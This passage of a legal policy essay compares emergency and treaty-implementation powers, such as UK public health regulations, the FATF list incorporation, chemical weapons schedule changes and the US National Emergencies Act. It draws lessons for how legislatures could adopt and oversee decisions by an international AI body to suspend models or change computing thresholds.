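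The section does not contain the word "recommendation", but the government clearly meant to include recommendations from the WHO. The official explanatory notes to the *Health and Social Care Act 2008*, which inserted Part 2A, give them as an example of what regulations could carry out. The Department of Health told a House of Lords committee that it wanted ministers to be able to take the kinds of action that the WHO "might recommend" under the International Health Regulations, the treaty on the spread of disease that the WHO adopted in 2005. Its memorandum, printed in UK Parliament's *Select Committee on Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Sixth Report*, gave the example of a non-binding 2005 World Health Assembly resolution that called for voluntary early action against avian flu.

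Neither the notes nor the memorandum is part of the Act, so someone affected by the regulations could still argue that a WHO recommendation is not an "agreement or arrangement", because states did not agree to its contents. The government could reply that states agreed to the system under which the WHO makes recommendations, and that Parliament must have meant "arrangement" to cover something looser than an agreement. The government would probably win, but an AI company with a lot of money at stake would have a strong reason to challenge similar wording in court. Parliament could avoid this litigation by writing "recommendation" into the statute.

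Ministers can choose what to do about a WHO recommendation. The department said it had worded the power so that the government need not adopt a recommendation "wholesale", and could sometimes go "slightly further" than it required. Regulations can allow officials to detain aircraft and ships, quarantine people, destroy goods or prohibit arrivals. The port health authorities gave the department a less drastic example, a consignment of giant African land snails that had leaked liquid into an aircraft's containers. These snails can carry parasites that cause meningitis, and the authorities wanted the power to make the airline disinfect the containers before reusing them.

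The regulations can also amend Acts of Parliament where an international agreement or arrangement makes that necessary. In 2008 the maximum penalty for an offence under the regulations was a fine of £20,000, plus £100 for each day the offence continued after conviction. This was lighter than the American maximum of 20 years in prison.

Most section 45B regulations stand unless either House votes them down. If the regulations amend an Act, both Houses must normally approve them first. In an urgent case, ministers can use the made affirmative procedure, in which the regulations take effect at once but lapse unless both Houses approve them within 28 days.

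People have less protection under section 45B regulations than under purely domestic health regulations, which are made under section 45C. Ministers must consider restrictions proportionate before imposing them under section 45C. If an official uses those regulations to impose a more serious measure, such as closing premises, the person or business affected must have a right of appeal to a magistrates' court, and any detention or quarantine must be reviewed at least every 28 days. These rules do not apply to section 45B regulations, which may provide for appeals and compensation but do not have to. Neither section allows compulsory medical treatment, including vaccination.

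The department treated borders differently because ports and airports are too busy for officials to go to a magistrate each time, and because the International Health Regulations already require the least intrusive measure that will work. The second reason depends on what the international agreement requires. Most of the draft AI treaties contain no similar protection for companies, so a British statute that carried out decisions made under them would have to provide it.

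Ministers have used the 1984 Act often. UK Parliament's *Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984 Work packageable things* lists 201 instruments since the start of the 2017–19 session, many of them from the pandemic that began in 2020. But ministers who have the power to act quickly are not obliged to do so. The department told the Lords committee that it would use section 45B to update border health rules dating from 1979, and the draft *Health Protection (Ships and Aircraft) Regulations 2013* still left the starting date blank.

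### How the powers compare

| Law | What starts the process | Must the executive act? | What an order can do | Protection for people affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations Act 1946 (UK) | A binding decision of the Security Council | No | Anything that appears necessary or expedient to apply the measures, including creating offences | None in the Act |
| UN Participation Act 1945, section 5 (US) | A binding decision of the Security Council | No | Control economic relations and communications with foreign countries and their nationals | No appeal or hearing, but Congress capped the penalties |
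| 21 U.S.C. 811(d)(1) (US) | An obligation under a treaty in effect on 1 May 1971 | Yes, but officials choose the schedule | Put a drug in an existing schedule | Officials can skip the usual findings and procedures |
| Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, section 45B (UK) | An international agreement or arrangement, apparently including a WHO recommendation | No | Restrict travellers, vehicles and goods, and amend Acts | No compulsory treatment, and regulations may provide for appeals |

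People can also ask a court to review whether an order falls within the power, even where the statute gives them no appeal. Review is less useful against orders under the 1946 Act than against those under the drug law, because it is hard to show that a provision did not appear expedient.

The sanctions laws give ministers or the president broad powers and give the people affected very little protection. This combination was easier to defend when a typical measure was an embargo against a foreign country. An AI order would usually name one or a few domestic companies, and could remove a product that other businesses depend on. The drug law is a better guide to limiting what an order can do, and section 45B shows better how to leave ministers a choice. Parliament or Congress could not make any of these laws work for AI just by changing the name of the international body.

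Australian law sets stricter conditions for using an emergency power. Under the *Biosecurity Act 2015*, the Governor-General may declare an emergency over an animal or plant disease if the agriculture minister is satisfied that it poses a severe and immediate threat, or is already causing harm, on a nationally significant scale. The declaration lasts three months at most, though the Governor-General can extend it repeatedly. The minister may then give "any direction to any person", even where it conflicts with another Australian law, and someone who disobeys can go to prison for five years. Before giving a direction, the minister must be satisfied that it is likely to work, is no more restrictive than the circumstances require, and will last only as long as necessary. Parliament cannot cancel the declaration through its usual power to disallow regulations.

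These agricultural powers do not depend on an international body. Australia's *National Health Security Act 2007*, by contrast, has a section on receiving WHO recommendations, next to the rules on sharing information about disease. A drafter could combine the two approaches, with one provision naming the official who receives the AI body's recommendation and another listing what the minister must be satisfied of before acting on it.

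### When the trigger is only advice

A minister who carries out a binding decision can easily answer critics by saying that the country had promised to comply. Parliament can still ask whether the order matches the decision, and a court can ask whether the statute allowed it, but the international body that made the decision has largely settled the merits of the measure. A recommendation isn't binding, so a minister who suspends a model on the advice of an AI body has to explain why the danger justified the loss to the company and its customers. Refusing to act breaks no treaty, but if the model then causes harm, the minister will have to explain why the government ignored a warning.

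The statute therefore has to be more specific. Section 5 can limit the president to what the Security Council decided because the decision is a fixed instruction from a body that the United States has promised to obey. A recommendation does not limit ministers well if they may adopt half of it or go slightly further, and it may be vague because its drafters can assume that each government will adapt it. Parliament would have to set the limit itself by listing the measures that an order may contain. It should also specify what the minister must find before making one. Section 45B requires no separate finding that a WHO recommendation is sound, which matters little when the regulation concerns ship certificates but would matter a great deal if it closed down a company's main product. The Australian conditions would fill this gap and oblige officials to examine the evidence themselves instead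 of citing the body's conclusion.

A light parliamentary procedure is also harder to justify for a recommendation that governments have not debated. The Department of Health argued that Parliament did not need to approve section 45B regulations in advance because the international agreement had "already undergone debate in international fora". This was reasonable for the avian flu resolution, which the World Health Assembly passed unanimously, but it would not be for a recommendation that a director-general issued alone or a technical panel agreed within a day. In those cases, members of Parliament have a stronger claim to debate the measure themselves, even if they do so after it has taken effect.

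Drafters would also have to decide whether the recommendation is a condition of the power or just one ground for using it. Ministers can already restrict travel under other parts of the health law without waiting for the WHO, and impose sanctions under the 2018 Act without waiting for the Security Council. A similar AI law would still work if the international body were deadlocked, or if one of its most powerful members were protecting its own company. But the recommendation would then have little legal force, and Parliament would in effect be giving ministers a general emergency power over AI. If the recommendation is a condition, as the Council's decision is under the 1946 Act, a minister cannot suspend a model because of a political quarrel with the company that made it. But ministers also cannot use that law against a danger they have identified themselves until the body agrees.

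## Can a recommendation become law without a further national decision?

A recommendation can become law without a further national decision if the legislature has agreed to this in advance. Under the sanctions, drug and health laws, a national official must still sign an order before anyone has to obey. Automatic incorporation removes the need for that signature. Tacit acceptance, a treaty procedure, removes the need for an earlier step, the state's express consent to a new international obligation. Under both, a change takes effect unless the government acts to stay out of it. Legislatures and governments have accepted this in several fields, but mostly for measures much milder than shutting down a company's main product.

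### How the two devices work

Automatic incorporation starts with a statute or regulation that attaches a duty to an outside list "as it has effect from time to time". British lawyers call this an ambulatory reference. A static reference would adopt the list as it stood on a particular date. When the outside body publishes a new version, the duty immediately covers everything in it. If the government dislikes the change, it has to make new law to escape it.

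Tacit acceptance operates between states. A state ratifies a treaty that allows certain changes without a fresh ratification. When the treaty organisation later adopts or recommends a change, it notifies the parties, and those that do not object by a fixed deadline are treated as having consented. Under the International Health Regulations, an objection exempts only the objecting state from the change, while under the Chemical Weapons Convention it leads to a vote that the objecting state can lose.

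A country can use tacit acceptance or automatic incorporation without the other. After tacit acceptance, a country like the United Kingdom owes a new duty to other states, but its companies have no new duties until domestic law changes. Automatic incorporation can change companies' duties even where no treaty obliges the state to change them. If a country used both, a decision at an international meeting could bind its companies without any further decision by the national government.

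### The Task Force lists in British law

The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its members meet in February, June and October, and after each meeting it updates two public lists. The "Call for Action" list, often called the black list, contains the countries with the most serious failings. The grey list contains countries "under increased monitoring", which have agreed to correct weaknesses by set dates.

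British regulations used to require extra checks on customers and transactions connected with any country on either list. For example, a bank might have to find out where a customer's money came from. The rules covered about 101,000 businesses, including banks, lawyers and estate agents.

From 2021 until January 2024, the regulations contained a separate British list, which ministers kept in line with the Task Force's. Ministers updated it eight times using the made affirmative procedure, so Parliament voted on each change after it had taken effect. Matching the Task Force's changes could require three orders and six debates a year, according to HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing (High-Risk Countries) (Amendment)* (2024).

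The updates came several weeks, and occasionally several months, after the Task Force's decisions, according to HM Treasury's *Enhanced due diligence* (2023). The delays in 2023 were particularly long. On 24 February the Task Force added Nigeria and South Africa to the grey list and removed Cambodia and Morocco, according to *List of Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2023), from New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs. Britain removed Cambodia and Morocco in an order published on 27 June, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *HM Treasury publishes Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing (High-Risk Countries) (Amendment) Regulations* (2023). It did not add Nigeria and South Africa until 5 December, according to AAT Comment's *High-Risk Third Countries and the treatment of Politically Exposed Persons (PEPs)*. That was 284 days after the Task Force's decision. The European Commission,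 which also needed a legal act to update its list, had added them on 17 May, according to Agence Europe's *Nigeria and South Africa added to EU list of high-risk third countries* (2023).

Working out the cost may have caused some of the British delay. For the December order, officials collected data that eleven multinational banks had taken a long time to compile. They estimated a net cost to business of £49.9 million a year, according to HM Treasury's *The Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing (High-Risk Countries) (Amendment) (No.2) Regulations 2023* (2023). The delay probably did limited harm, because firms already had to consider other signs that a country was risky, and some international banks were already making extra checks on the countries the order added.

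Britain removed the delay in two steps. A 2023 Act allowed the money laundering regulations to refer to the Task Force's lists as they change. Ministers then signed the new regulations and laid them before Parliament on 22 January 2024, and brought them into force the next day, according to *The Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing (High-Risk Countries) (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024). No country's status changed when they took effect, because the British list already matched the Task Force's.

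A Commons committee debated the regulations for 19 minutes, and no party opposed them (Parallel Parliament, *Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing (High-Risk Countries) (Amendment) Regulations 2024*, 2024). Stuart McDonald, a Scottish National Party member, saw "a slight gap in accountability", because MPs would have fewer chances to ask ministers why they followed the lists unchanged. He asked why Gibraltar was listed but Sudan, which was in a civil war, was not. In the Lords, a minister acknowledged that a scrutiny committee had noted the loss of parliamentary oversight (Parallel Parliament, 2024). She promised to deposit a letter in both Houses' libraries after each Task Force meeting. When a peer asked how members could raise concerns in future, she suggested writing to the minister.

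This loss was limited. The government had always copied the Task Force's list, so the earlier debates had not produced a different one, and British officials take part in the Task Force's discussions. But the debates regularly brought a minister before Parliament to explain the policy. Parliament also lost information about costs. HM Treasury prepared no full impact assessment for the January 2024 regulations because they added no countries. After that, new listings needed no British order, so officials had no order whose costs they could assess.

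Ministers can still depart from the Task Force's list, but the procedure is slower than before. According to the UK Government's *Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* (2023), if ministers want to add a country that the Task Force has not listed, or exempt one that it has, both Houses must approve the regulations before they take effect. Previously, ministers could change the UK list at once and seek approval afterwards. Members of either House who object to a listing cannot start this process themselves, because the Treasury has to propose the regulations.

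### Why Britain narrowed the link

The Task Force had never asked for extra checks on every grey-listed country. When it listed South Africa and Nigeria, it said that it "does not call for the application of enhanced due diligence measures" (BNN Bloomberg, 2023). Britain had added that requirement itself, to a list of countries that were correcting their failings.

Ministers limited the automatic link to the black list in *The Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026), made on 9 June and in force 21 days later. The government expected the change to save firms £178 million a year, according to Westminster Brief's *Draft Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026). An opposition MP pointed out that North Korea, Iran and Myanmar would remain covered but Syria and Yemen would not. Firms must still make extra checks on any customer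 they judge to be high-risk.

The government needed 27 months to stop the grey list from binding firms automatically, whereas a new listing had bound them as soon as the Task Force published it. The Treasury opened its consultation in March 2024, two months after creating the automatic link, and received 224 responses, according to HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026). The consultation covered many other rules, so narrowing the link alone might have been quicker.

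An AI law could easily repeat the mistake. Suppose an international AI body published a list of models under increased monitoring, to encourage their developers to correct faults. If a British statute automatically suspended every model on the list, the body might hesitate to list a model with a minor fault, and developers would have a reason to hide faults from the body.

### Changing the chemical weapons schedules

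The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts dangerous chemicals into three schedules, which determine what states must declare and what inspectors can check. Article XV provides a simplified procedure for changing them:

1. A state sends a proposal to the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), who has 60 days to evaluate it.
2. The Executive Council, made up of 41 member states, has 90 days from receiving the proposal to make a recommendation.
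3. If the Council recommends adoption, the parties approve the change by silence unless one of them objects within 90 days.
4. If a party objects, the Conference of all the parties decides, by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus.
5. The change normally enters into force for every party 180 days after the Director-General notifies them of its approval.

An objecting state therefore gets a debate but no exemption. If it loses the vote, it must accept the change or leave the Convention.

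The parties first updated the schedules after the attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018 with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding Novichoks to Schedule 1, the strictest, and the Council recommended this on 14 January 2019. Russia objected at first but dropped its objection after making its own proposal, according to TribLive's *Chemical weapons watchdog adds Novichok to banned list*. The Conference adopted both proposals on 27 November 2019 (OPCW, 2019), by consensus. The Director-General notified the parties on 10 December, and the changes entered into force on 7 June 2020 (OPCW, 2020).

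In the best-known use of this procedure, then, the parties made an express decision rather than accepting the change tacitly. The change entered into force almost 17 months after the Council's recommendation. Without an objection, it would have taken about nine months. The Convention had been in force since 1997, and the Director-General, Fernando Arias, said that this was the first update in the history of its Annex on Chemicals, which contains the schedules, as Fox News reported.

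Governments used the 180 days to adjust their laws. In January 2020, China asked for comments on a revised national list of monitored chemicals (ChemLinked, 2020). In March, Canada's foreign minister announced controls under the Canadian statute that implements the Convention (WorldECR, *Canada adds Salisbury attack chemicals to control list*, 2020). Governments would have no time to make such adjustments if a treaty changed an AI threshold overnight.

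The parties also had less at stake than they would have had with an entirely new ban, because the Convention already prohibited using any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it was on a schedule. Adding Novichoks brought declarations, inspections and stricter limits on making and holding them, but few legitimate businesses depended on the chemicals.

### Ozone and infectious disease

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which controls substances that damage the ozone layer, goes further by allowing its parties to make some decisions that no party can opt out of. These decisions, called adjustments, change the size and timing of the cuts for substances already under control. The parties must receive a proposed adjustment at least six months before they meet to decide on it. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the developing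 and the developed countries voting. The adjustment normally binds every party six months after the official notice.

The original Protocol required only a 50 percent cut in chlorofluorocarbons, the best-known of these substances. In 1990 the parties used adjustments, which a majority can adopt, to turn this into a complete phase-out by 2000. In 1992 they moved the date for developed countries to 1996. An adjustment can change how far and how fast the parties must cut a substance that is already controlled, but it cannot add a new group of substances. When the parties wanted to phase down hydrofluorocarbons in 2016, they therefore had to adopt an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

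American law does not copy the adjustments automatically. The Clean Air Act instead requires the Environmental Protection Agency to issue regulations with a faster schedule if the parties adopt one. (In *NRDC v EPA*, an American appeals court later declined to treat another kind of decision by the parties as enforceable law.)

The International Health Regulations cover a much broader subject, and each state can reject an amendment for itself. In June 2024 the World Health Assembly, in which the WHO's member states vote, adopted amendments that created a new alert level called a "pandemic emergency" and required each state to designate a national authority. Most states had until 19 July 2025 to reject the amendments, which entered into force on 19 September for those that did not. The United States, Italy and Israel were among the states that rejected them.

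Because silence counts as acceptance, the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations would have bound the United States if it had done nothing, even though it had already announced that it was leaving the WHO. Its health secretary and secretary of state rejected the amendments one day before the deadline. Congress did not vote, so the right to opt out gave control to the executive rather than the legislature.

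A state can also reject an amendment to gain time. In 2022 the Assembly shortened the period for rejecting future amendments from 18 months to ten. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia rejected that change, so they still had 18 months to reject the 2024 amendments. New Zealand's incoming coalition parties had agreed to reject the change while they tested the amendments against the national interest. This flexibility helps legislatures, but it can leave states working under different versions of the same rules during an emergency.

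| Procedure | What can change | When the change takes effect | How a state can stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Force lists in British law | The countries that require extra checks | When the Task Force publishes the list | Make regulations that both Houses approve first |
| Chemical weapons schedules | The chemicals subject to limits, declaration and inspection | Normally 180 days after notice of approval | Only by leaving the Convention |
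| Montreal Protocol adjustments | The size and timing of cuts for controlled substances | Normally six months after official notice | Only by leaving the Protocol |
| International Health Regulations amendments | States' duties on infectious disease | 12 months after notice of adoption | Reject the amendment within ten months |

### Would the same conditions hold for AI?

In these cases, legislatures and governments gave up a later decision when they could foresee fairly well what they were accepting. The subject was usually narrow and technical, and they could read the list or schedule before agreeing to be bound by future versions. They also had notice of changes and some way to leave. Where one of these conditions is weaker, another partly makes up for it. The health regulations have the broadest subject but the easiest exit. Montreal adjustments allow no opt-out but give long notice.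 The Task Force's lists take effect at once but only require extra checks. HM Treasury noted that there is generally time to prepare for them because the Task Force assesses countries at a predictable pace.

Tacit acceptance is poorly suited to emergencies. Under the three treaty procedures, a final decision takes legal effect between six months and a year after notice of it, and a British bill can pass in less time. The advantage of these procedures is that they bind nearly every party on the same day without ratification. Only automatic incorporation is fast enough to restrict a model within days.

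**A computing threshold** comes closest to meeting the conditions. A developer can calculate how much computing power a training run will use, and the legislature can understand what a higher or lower number would do. But the draft AI treaties that let an official change a threshold with immediate effect omit the notice that made Montreal adjustments acceptable. A legislature could compensate by limiting automatic changes to rules with milder consequences. For example, it could let the international body move the threshold for reporting a training run anywhere between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, but require a minister's order for any change to a prohibition. Officials could estimate the costs at both ends of that range before the vote, which would partly replace the assessments that Britain stopped making for Task Force listings. Automatic incorporation would work well for the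 reporting threshold, because the body could revise the number often and a mistake would mostly mean extra paperwork for companies.

**Suspending a particular model** fails most of the tests. The list would be empty when Parliament voted, and each later entry would be one company's product. Giving months of notice would defeat the purpose. An exit might also come too late, since customers who switched to a competitor during a mistaken suspension might not return. Countries take part in a long assessment before the Task Force lists them, but an AI company might learn of its suspension from the published list. If speed were essential, a statute could delay the suspension for 48 hours and let a minister stop it within that time. The suspension would still take effect by default, but a named person would be responsible for not stopping it.

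**A research ban** is the least suitable measure for automatic updates. No laboratory test can settle whether a new training method belongs to a forbidden field of research, as a test can for whether a sample contains a scheduled substance. Researchers who could go to prison need to know where the boundary lies, and an international body could move it a long way by changing a few words. The parties to the Montreal Protocol required ratification for new substances, even though chemists could define them exactly. A legislature might reasonably accept automatic updates to a list of precisely defined techniques within a ban it had already debated, but extending the ban to another field should require a new national decision.

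## How can a legislature keep control of a power it has given away?

A legislature keeps the most control over a delegated power when each use of it expires unless members vote to continue it. It keeps much less when a measure runs until members vote to stop it, which in the United States can take two-thirds of both chambers. Legislators can also set limits in advance by defining when the executive can use the power and requiring it to give reasons. Most of these controls depend on a signed order, so they suit a discretionary power better than automatic incorporation.

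### Before anyone uses the power

The simplest control is a narrow definition of the emergency. Congress left one out of the National Emergencies Act of 1976, as the Russian newspaper Kommersant notes in *Спецрежимный президент*. A president who declares an emergency under the Act gains powers under provisions of other statutes that would otherwise not be in effect (Congressional Research Service, *National Emergencies Act*). Nearly 100 of those provisions require only the declaration (Diamond 2026, *One Emergency After Another*).

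One of them waives limits on the president's authority to direct investment in domestic industry. President Trump used it after declaring an energy emergency on his first day back in office. Diamond, who works for an environmental law organisation, argues that the declared shortage was a pretext, because the administration was trying to block wind power at the same time. Even a sympathetic court would have struggled to test the waiver, because Congress had set no standard for using it other than the declaration.

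Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is stricter. It lets ministers make emergency regulations on a very wide range of subjects, but only if an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur. The regulations must also be necessary to deal with the emergency, and the need must be urgent.

A legislature can also require someone other than the minister to decide whether an emergency exists. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) describes a similar arrangement in the Roman Republic. The Senate could propose a dictatorship, and one or both of the two consuls then appointed the dictator. A consul could not appoint himself, so the consuls had good reason to resist unless the danger was real. Rome had about ninety dictators in three hundred years, and none stayed beyond the six-month limit.

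A recommendation from an AI body could provide the same protection if the statute made it a condition of using the power. The protection is weaker if the minister's own government can prompt the recommendation, for example by supplying the evidence through a national testing institute.

A legislature could also require ministers to consult a committee. While Parliament was considering the 2004 Act, Patrick Mercer, a Conservative MP, proposed that a joint committee of privy counsellors check emergency regulations before ministers laid them, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 26* (2004). The committee's members would have reflected the balance of parties in the Commons. Parliament passed the Act without this committee.

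The idea would suit AI orders better than it suits floods, because the evidence against a model may include trade secrets or details of how to misuse it, which ministers could not safely show the whole House. A dozen members could meet the same afternoon and read it in private. But they could not explain to their colleagues why they had agreed, so the rest of the House would have to trust them.

### When a minister makes the order

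The *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* requires the person making emergency regulations to declare in writing that the conditions for making them are met, that every provision is appropriate for dealing with the emergency, and that the regulations are proportionate to the emergency and compatible with human rights law. If a minister signs without evidence, opponents can challenge each of these statements.

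Under South Africa's constitution, as reproduced in Acts Online's *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, 1996*, a president who declares a state of national defence must promptly tell Parliament the reasons, where the forces are and how many people are involved. An AI statute could similarly ask for the text of the recommendation, the minister's own assessment of it and an estimate of what the order will cost the company and its customers. Britain lost this kind of estimate when it linked its money laundering rules directly to the Financial Action Task Force's lists.

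Requiring a government only to give reasons achieves little. In September 2026 Trump renewed the emergency that President George W. Bush had declared three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, explaining in the notice that "the terrorist threat continues", according to Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*. In January he had extended the energy emergency without any further explanation, as Diamond notes.

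Ackerman proposes giving the legislative minority control over information during an emergency. Writing about terrorism, he reasoned that security services that had failed to prevent an attack would try to shift the blame. A testing institute would have the same motive if it had cleared a model a month before the model caused serious harm.

### Approval after the order takes effect

Under the made affirmative procedure, the Houses vote on an order only after it has taken effect. British public health law gives them 28 days to approve it, not counting longer recesses. The first lockdown regulations for England took effect on 26 March 2020, while the Commons was in recess, and MPs approved them on 4 May, 39 days later. If MPs had rejected them, the restrictions would have ended, but people would already have spent five weeks at home. Similarly, a company suspended by an order might not regain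 its customers even if the Houses later rejected the order.

The Civil Contingencies Act sets much tighter deadlines. Ministers must lay emergency regulations before Parliament as soon as is reasonably practicable. Under section 27 (*Part 2 Emergency powers*), the regulations lapse seven days after being laid unless both Houses have approved them. The two Houses can also amend or end them at any time by passing resolutions, without a new Act. Few other British regulations allow Parliament to amend them.

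This deadline still applies during a recess. If Parliament is not due to meet within five days of ministers making the regulations, section 28 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* requires it to be recalled within that time. Even approved regulations expire 30 days after ministers make them. Ministers can then make new ones, but these need a new vote.

An emergency change under the two draft superintelligence treaties also lasts thirty days. A British law with the 2004 Act's deadlines could therefore enforce such a change quickly and for almost its full term, and Parliament would still vote on it in the first week or so.

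Some MPs also wanted a final limit. An amendment recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 25* (2004) would have ended any series of renewed regulations after 90 days and barred new ones for the same emergency. Parliament did not adopt it. A fixed limit is risky when nobody knows how long the danger will last. But the amendment would have forced ministers to introduce a bill within the 90 days, which is enough time for one to pass on the normal timetable.

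### Ministers can choose a weaker law

No British government appears to have used these emergency powers, which the Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act (2004) Post-Implementation Review* calls a last resort. During the pandemic, ministers relied on the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984 and the new Coronavirus Act. In committee evidence published by UK Parliament, Professor King defended the new Act partly because renewing its powers every month under the 2004 Act would have been "untenable".

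He had a point, since the pandemic lasted far longer than the floods or fuel shortages for which a thirty-day limit makes sense. But as a result, the law with the strictest parliamentary controls went unused in the largest national emergency since Parliament passed it.

Much the same happened in South Africa. Section 37 of its constitution, which Acts Online reproduces, limits a state of emergency to 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for no more than three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority of all the Assembly's members, and any later one needs at least 60 percent of them. In a chamber of 400, that means 201 votes and then 240, and absent members in effect count against the extension. The Assembly must hold a public debate before each vote.

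During the pandemic, the South African government declared a state of disaster rather than a state of emergency. It used an ordinary statute that lets a minister extend a state of disaster month by month without a vote in the Assembly, and this one lasted about two years. The Democratic Alliance, then the main opposition party, went to court. In *Democratic Alliance v Minister of Co-operative Governance and Traditional Affairs*, the Supreme Court of Appeal considered whether this was in effect a state of emergency and whether Parliament had enough oversight of it.

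The drafters of an AI law would face the same problem. If a telecommunications or national security statute already allowed ministers to suspend a model, they could use that statute to avoid the new law's deadlines. Parliament could prevent this by letting ministers restrict a model on safety grounds only under the new law, or by applying the same deadlines to the older powers when ministers use them for that purpose.

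### Rising majorities for renewal

Ackerman proposed a stricter version of the South African rule, which he called the "supermajoritarian escalator". The executive could act alone for at most one week if the legislature was sitting, or two weeks if it was not. After that the emergency would proceed as follows:

- A simple majority could continue it for two or three months.
- Sixty percent could continue it for another two months.
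- Seventy percent could continue it for two months more.
- Every extension after that would need eighty percent.

After about half a year, 21 members of a 100-seat chamber could end the emergency. Ackerman did not expect eighty percent support to last long in any modern democracy unless terrorist attacks continued.

He gave several reasons for raising the threshold instead of repeating the same vote. Legislators who repeatedly renew an emergency begin to treat it as normal, even if they debate it each time. The governing party may also exploit an emergency at elections by telling voters to rally behind the party, which is harder when the emergency continues only with the opposition's consent. A president who knows that the next vote will be harder to win has reason to use the powers with restraint. Legislators who dislike the emergency can vote for it at first, when the public is frightened,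 and later oppose another renewal on the grounds that they have already supported it twice.

These arguments depend on the need for emergency powers fading. Ackerman thought their main purpose after an attack was to reassure the public, and panic does subside. But a model that can break into computer networks will be just as capable six months later, and more people may know how to use it. A rising threshold for renewal could therefore lead to the model's release while it was still just as dangerous. The company would need to persuade only a fifth of the members, not a majority, to block renewal.

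The escalator makes more sense for broad powers over a whole industry than for suspending one dangerous model. For a single model, having to win a simple majority every month or two would still force ministers to produce up-to-date evidence. If the danger proved lasting, Parliament could deal with the model in an ordinary statute.

An ordinary law is also a poor place for a rule about special majorities, because a simple majority can later change the law. In 2011 the UK Parliament required a two-thirds vote of MPs for most early elections. In 2019 the government could not get two-thirds, so Parliament called an election by passing a short Act, which needed only a simple majority. South Africa's 60 percent rule is safer because it is part of the constitution. Ackerman accepted that his plan had no chance as an amendment to the US Constitution and suggested putting much of it in a "framework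 statute", which a later simple majority could also change.

### How Congress lost its veto

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act to deal with old emergencies and prevent new ones from lingering. A Senate committee formed in 1973 had found four emergencies still in effect, including one Franklin Roosevelt declared over the banks in 1933, as Becky Little writes on History.com. The Act ended the powers based on those emergencies and introduced three safeguards, according to the watchdog group POGO. An emergency would expire after a year unless the president renewed it, Congress would consider every six months whether to end it, and Congress could end it at any time by concurrent resolution.

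A concurrent resolution passes both chambers of Congress but does not go to the president. When Congress uses one to cancel an executive action taken under a statute, lawyers call this a legislative veto. Some statutes gave the veto to a single chamber. The veto was attractive because Congress could delegate a broad power and still cancel a particular use of it by simple majority.

The Supreme Court ended the bargain in *INS v. Chadha* in 1983. Jagdish Chadha had overstayed his student visa, and the immigration authorities had suspended his deportation under a power that Congress had given them. The House of Representatives alone passed a resolution cancelling the suspension, as the statute allowed. The Court held that the resolution was legislation because it changed Chadha's legal rights. The Constitution requires legislation to pass both chambers and then go to the president to sign or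 veto, and the resolution had done neither.

A concurrent resolution ending an emergency has the second of these defects, because it does not go to the president. In 1985 Congress therefore amended the National Emergencies Act to require a joint resolution, according to the notes published by govinfo. A joint resolution does go to the president, who will usually veto one that ends an emergency he declared. Congress needs two-thirds of the votes in each chamber to override a veto, so since *Chadha* the president has needed the support of only a little over a third of one chamber to keep an emergency in force. Under the original 1976 Act, a simple majority in each chamber could end it.

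The dispute over tariffs on Canada illustrates the difference. In February 2025 Trump declared an emergency over drugs crossing the northern border and used it to impose the tariffs. In April the Senate voted 51 to 48 to end the emergency, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The Senate passed another resolution in October, which the House received and held without a vote, according to The Lobby News' *A joint resolution terminating the national emergency declared to impose duties*.

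The House passed its own version by 219 to 211 in February 2026, but it was still with a Senate committee in April, according to The Lobby News' *Relating to a national emergency by the President on February 1, 2025*. Majorities in both chambers had thus voted to end the emergency, but on different texts. Trump would probably have vetoed an agreed text, since his economic adviser Kevin Hassett had already told reporters that the president "will make sure they don't repeal his tariffs" (Fortune, 2026). With 430 members voting, the House would have needed 287 votes to override a veto, 68 more than the resolution received. The Supreme Court, not Congress, stopped Trump's use of emergency powers for global tariffs, ruling in February 2026 that the statute he relied on did not allow them.

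Several bills would reverse the default. The ARTICLE ONE Act of 2019 would have ended every emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it, according to *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of "National Emergencies"* (Aftergood, 2019). A 2025 bill published by govinfo would allow 20 session days in the Senate and 20 legislative days in the House for approval, and a June 2026 text published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would also require Congress to approve each renewal. *Chadha* does not prevent this, because Congress would be passing a law to continue the emergency, not cancelling it by resolution. Under such a rule, the House vote of 219 to 211 against the Canadian emergency would have been enough to end it, because both chambers would have had to approve it.

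Support for the idea has revived since the midterm elections. Somin (2026), in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, urges Congress to use its opportunity to begin enacting limits. But Diamond expects Trump to veto any bill that reduces his powers, so reform would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. Congress would have the same difficulty if it regretted granting an AI power. It has the most influence before it passes the original statute, when a president who wants the power has a reason to accept an expiry rule.

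### Votes that Congress must take quickly and cannot amend

Congress has sometimes made itself vote by a deadline on a package written by someone else. Members found it hard to close unneeded military bases because each base employed voters in someone's district. Under a 1990 law, the Defense Department proposed a list of closures, and an independent commission reviewed it and could change it. The president then had to accept or reject the whole list. If he accepted it, Congress could not remove individual bases, and the closures went ahead unless it passed a joint resolution of disapproval within 45 days.

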